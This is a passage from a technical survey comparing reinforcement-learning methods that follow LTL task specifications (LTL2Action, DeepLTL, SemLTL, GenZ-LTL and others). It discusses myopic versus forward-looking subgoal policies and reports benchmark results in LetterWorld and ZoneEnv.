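and until then the option uses the ordinary Q-learning target. For the coffee option with ξ = [office], accurate values would give targets of 0.282 at station A and 0.590 at station B, the same as in QRM. QRM, however, has to learn a new Q-function for every RM state of a new task, while a network that has trained on many lists can estimate the value of one it has never seen.

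Xu and Fekri train V partly on the returns that the agent collected over many steps, so information about distant rewards spreads faster than with one-step updates. They also relabel failed attempts with the list of subgoals that the agent did complete. For a new formula, the agent works out every list of subgoals that would satisfy it and follows the one with the highest value. For example, "a, then b or c, then d or e" gives four lists.

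A myopic baseline used the same networks and training method but without the future subgoals. It learned quickly at first but ended with the worst overall performance of all the methods. The full method also learned faster than two baselines that take the original formula as input. In a further test, removing the relabelling hurt performance more than removing V.

### Rewriting the formula after every step

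*LTL2Action*, by Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the policy the whole remaining formula. After each step, a procedure called progression removes whatever the agent has completed. For example, "eventually red, and after that eventually green" becomes "eventually green" once the agent reaches red. A neural network turns the current formula into a list of numbers, which the policy uses along with its observation of the environment. The agent receives 1 for satisfying the formula and −1 for making it impossible to satisfy.

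The remaining formula has the same role as an RM state. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy conditioned only on the environment state and the remaining formula earns the same expected discounted return as the best policy conditioned on the full history. The method is flat learning over the product of environment states and remaining formulas, except that a single policy covers a large family of tasks.

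Their myopic baseline observes only whether each event would advance the formula, leave it unchanged or make it unsatisfiable. They tested both the baseline and LTL2Action in LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid on which each of 12 letters appears twice. The table compares the baseline with the version of LTL2Action that was pretrained on formulas without an environment. The discount factor is 0.94.

| Tasks | LTL2Action, total reward | Myopic, total reward | LTL2Action, discounted | Myopic, discounted |
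|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sequences in parallel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sequences with letters to avoid | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Longer sequences with letters to avoid | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

In the first row, both agents complete every task, so the loss appears only in the discounted return. At this discount factor, the difference between 0.48 and 0.40 corresponds to about three extra steps.

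In the third row's comparison, Vaezipoor and colleagues found that myopic policies generalised worse to unseen instructions than policies that took account of the rest of the task, even on tasks longer than those in training. They note that a myopic policy might reasonably be expected to generalise better because it has less to learn, which is a common argument for decomposition. The longer tasks, however, had the same general form as the training tasks.

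### Choosing among complete plans

LTL2Action has to learn how to interpret formulas, and its reward works only for tasks that the agent can complete or fail in finite time. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) avoids both limits by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine for infinite sequences of events. A sequence satisfies the formula if it makes the automaton visit an accepting state infinitely often.

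DeepLTL then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
2. It converts each path into a sequence of pairs. Each pair lists the events that the agent should bring about next and the events it should avoid meanwhile.
3. A value function estimates how well the policy would do on each sequence from the current environment state.
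4. The agent follows the sequence with the highest value until the automaton changes state, and then chooses again.

The policy takes the whole sequence as input, so it can approach the first target in a way that suits the second. Looking ahead also helps with safety. If the task is to reach green or yellow without ever touching blue, the agent can choose yellow when the route to green passes close to a blue zone. Training uses sequences rather than formulas, so the designer does not have to guess which formulas the agent will face.

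In later tests by Abate and colleagues, DeepLTL completed 98% of a set of short LetterWorld tasks, compared with 67% for LTL2Action. In ZoneEnv, where a robot drives between coloured zones on a walled plane, DeepLTL completed 93% and LTL2Action 52%.

Searching for paths can take too long. With |Q| automaton states, the number of paths can approach e · |Q|!, which is almost a million for nine states. Real automata usually have far fewer connections than this worst case, but DeepLTL still failed to produce its first action within ten minutes on several of the larger tasks.

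### Reading the future from automaton labels

Abate and colleagues developed SemLTL (February 2026) to avoid this search. It uses a newer translation that labels each automaton state with the formulas still to be satisfied. The agent builds only the states it visits and computes the policy's input directly from their labels.

Part of the input measures how much closer each event would bring the formula to being satisfied. The method treats the parts of the formula as independent yes-or-no statements and calculates the fraction of their combinations that make the formula true. For "eventually red, and eventually yellow forever", this is one combination in four. After the agent has reached red, it is one of the two remaining combinations. Reaching red therefore raises the fraction from 0.25 to 0.5, while reaching yellow leaves it unchanged for now.

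This measure alone is myopic because it considers only the next event. A second measure records, for each pair of events, how important one becomes after the other has happened. In the example, it indicates that yellow matters after red.

A small test, modelled on the two rooms with locking doors, shows why the second measure is necessary. The agent must get a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Both rooms have a parcel, but the hammer and the wrench are in different rooms, and the agent can enter a room only by a one-way conveyor belt. Without the second measure, SemLTL succeeded in only 50% of episodes, the most an agent can achieve if it considers only the parcel. With it, the agent learned the optimal policy.

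On a family of LetterWorld tasks whose automata have 1,072 states on average, SemLTL succeeded in 91% of episodes and built about seven states per episode. LTL2Action succeeded in 12%, and DeepLTL ran out of time. Where DeepLTL can finish its search, it does about as well as SemLTL or better on tasks that end. On one set of ZoneEnv tasks, for example, it succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 93% for SemLTL. On tasks that never end, SemLTL had the higher average on every set where DeepLTL could finish. When the robot had to visit several zones in order and eventually stay in one, SemLTL averaged 2,503 visits to accepting states per episode, compared with 914 for DeepLTL.

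### The case for one subgoal at a time

A policy that takes account of later subtasks must handle many possible sequences of them. LetterWorld has 12 letters, so there are 12 single targets but 12³ = 1,728 ordered lists of three. A policy trained on short lists may perform poorly on longer ones.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, therefore argue for staying myopic. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also starts from a Büchi automaton, but its policy receives only one event to reach and a set of events to avoid. After the agent reaches the subgoal, the method selects the next one. Even in a long task, the policy receives only the kinds of input it met in training.

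Two other features support this design:

- **Simpler observations.** Once the subgoal is fixed, the agent needs to know only what to reach and what to avoid. In ZoneEnv, the method merges the distance sensors for all the colours to avoid into one reading, so the policy doesn't have to distinguish between colours.
- **Strict safety constraints.** Touching a forbidden zone makes the task impossible, so the method treats avoidance as a constraint rather than as a penalty to trade against speed. A second value function estimates the worst violation that the current policy would cause.

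The table gives average results for four tasks per row. Steps count only successful episodes.

| Tasks | Success, GenZ-LTL | Success, DeepLTL | Steps, GenZ-LTL | Steps, DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, simpler | 98% | 87% | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 95% | 76% | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| ZoneEnv, simpler | 99% | 91% | 255 | 220 |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 98% | 87% | 409 | 505 |

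On the simpler ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL needed 16% more steps than DeepLTL, which is the kind of loss myopic policies should cause. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepLTL had probably been trained on the same sequences of subgoals, so it could plan efficient routes. On the more complex tasks, whose sequences were longer than those in training, DeepLTL needed more steps than GenZ-LTL.

The difference in safety was larger on tasks that never end. When the robot had to keep visiting blue and green without touching yellow or magenta, it broke the rule in 7% of episodes with GenZ-LTL and 39% with DeepLTL.

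These results show that a myopic method can do very well, but they do not show that ignoring the future is the reason. GenZ-LTL also changes the observations and the treatment of safety, and both changes could help a policy that considers the whole sequence. Guo and colleagues tested their method without the simpler observations and found that it still violated constraints less often than DeepLTL. The fairest comparison would be with a policy that looks ahead and uses the same safety method and simpler observations, but they did not test one.

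The amount of training may also matter. Guo and colleagues trained every method for 15 million steps, while Abate and colleagues used 20 million in LetterWorld and 300 million in ZoneEnv. DeepLTL did better in Abate and colleagues' LetterWorld test, although the tasks may differ.

Abate and colleagues argue that decomposition, as used in methods like GenZ-LTL, makes generalisation easier but removes context the agent may need. In their conveyor-belt example, such a policy cannot exceed 50% however long it trains, because it receives the same input in both tasks. They did not run GenZ-LTL itself, but the limit follows from what such a policy can observe.

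Both positions are consistent with the evidence. In LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, the agent can usually reach the next target from wherever it finished the last one, so a bad exit state only adds some steps. But an agent stuck behind a one-way belt can't complete the task. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If their agent runs out of subgoals to try, it reports failure, even though a different earlier choice might have led to a solution.

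### What each repair gives up

| Method | What the agent can reuse | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCoRM | one policy per subtask, within a task | the bonus is known only after the episode | claimed optimal with tables, but fails if a shared subtask needs different endings |
| Future-dependent options | one set of networks for many lists of subgoals | training on many lists | no proof of optimality |
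| LTL2Action | one policy for a family of formulas | learning to interpret formulas | the best policy over its inputs is globally optimal, but a network may not find it |
| DeepLTL | one policy for many sequences | searching all paths before acting | optimal only if its policy and value estimates are |
| SemLTL | one policy for many formulas | training on increasingly difficult formulas | none, since its input only approximates the future |
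| GenZ-LTL | one policy for any single subgoal | extra steps or dead ends | none, and it can miss solutions |

QCoRM offers the least reuse across tasks. Its coffee policy depends on the best episode for one task, so the agent may have to relearn the policy if the office moves. The LTL-based methods need no further training for a new formula, but their policies don't contain a fixed skill such as "get coffee". The behaviour changes with the rest of the formula, so the agent has to practise fetching coffee in many contexts.

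The networks also weaken the guarantees. LTL2Action has a theorem that its inputs contain enough information for an optimal policy, but Vaezipoor and colleagues still measured total rewards below 1 on some tasks. SemLTL's measures leave out some information. For example, the first measure is 0.25 for "eventually red, and never red", a formula that no sequence of events can satisfy.

If every subgoal has a single exit state and steps carry no penalty, a myopic policy loses little or nothing, and GenZ-LTL's simpler training is an advantage. If a subgoal has several exit states, a designer can estimate how much their continuation values differ before choosing a method. When the differences are small, the loss may be acceptable in exchange for a policy that handles long, unfamiliar tasks. When the environment has locked doors or one-way belts, the policy needs to take later subtasks into account.
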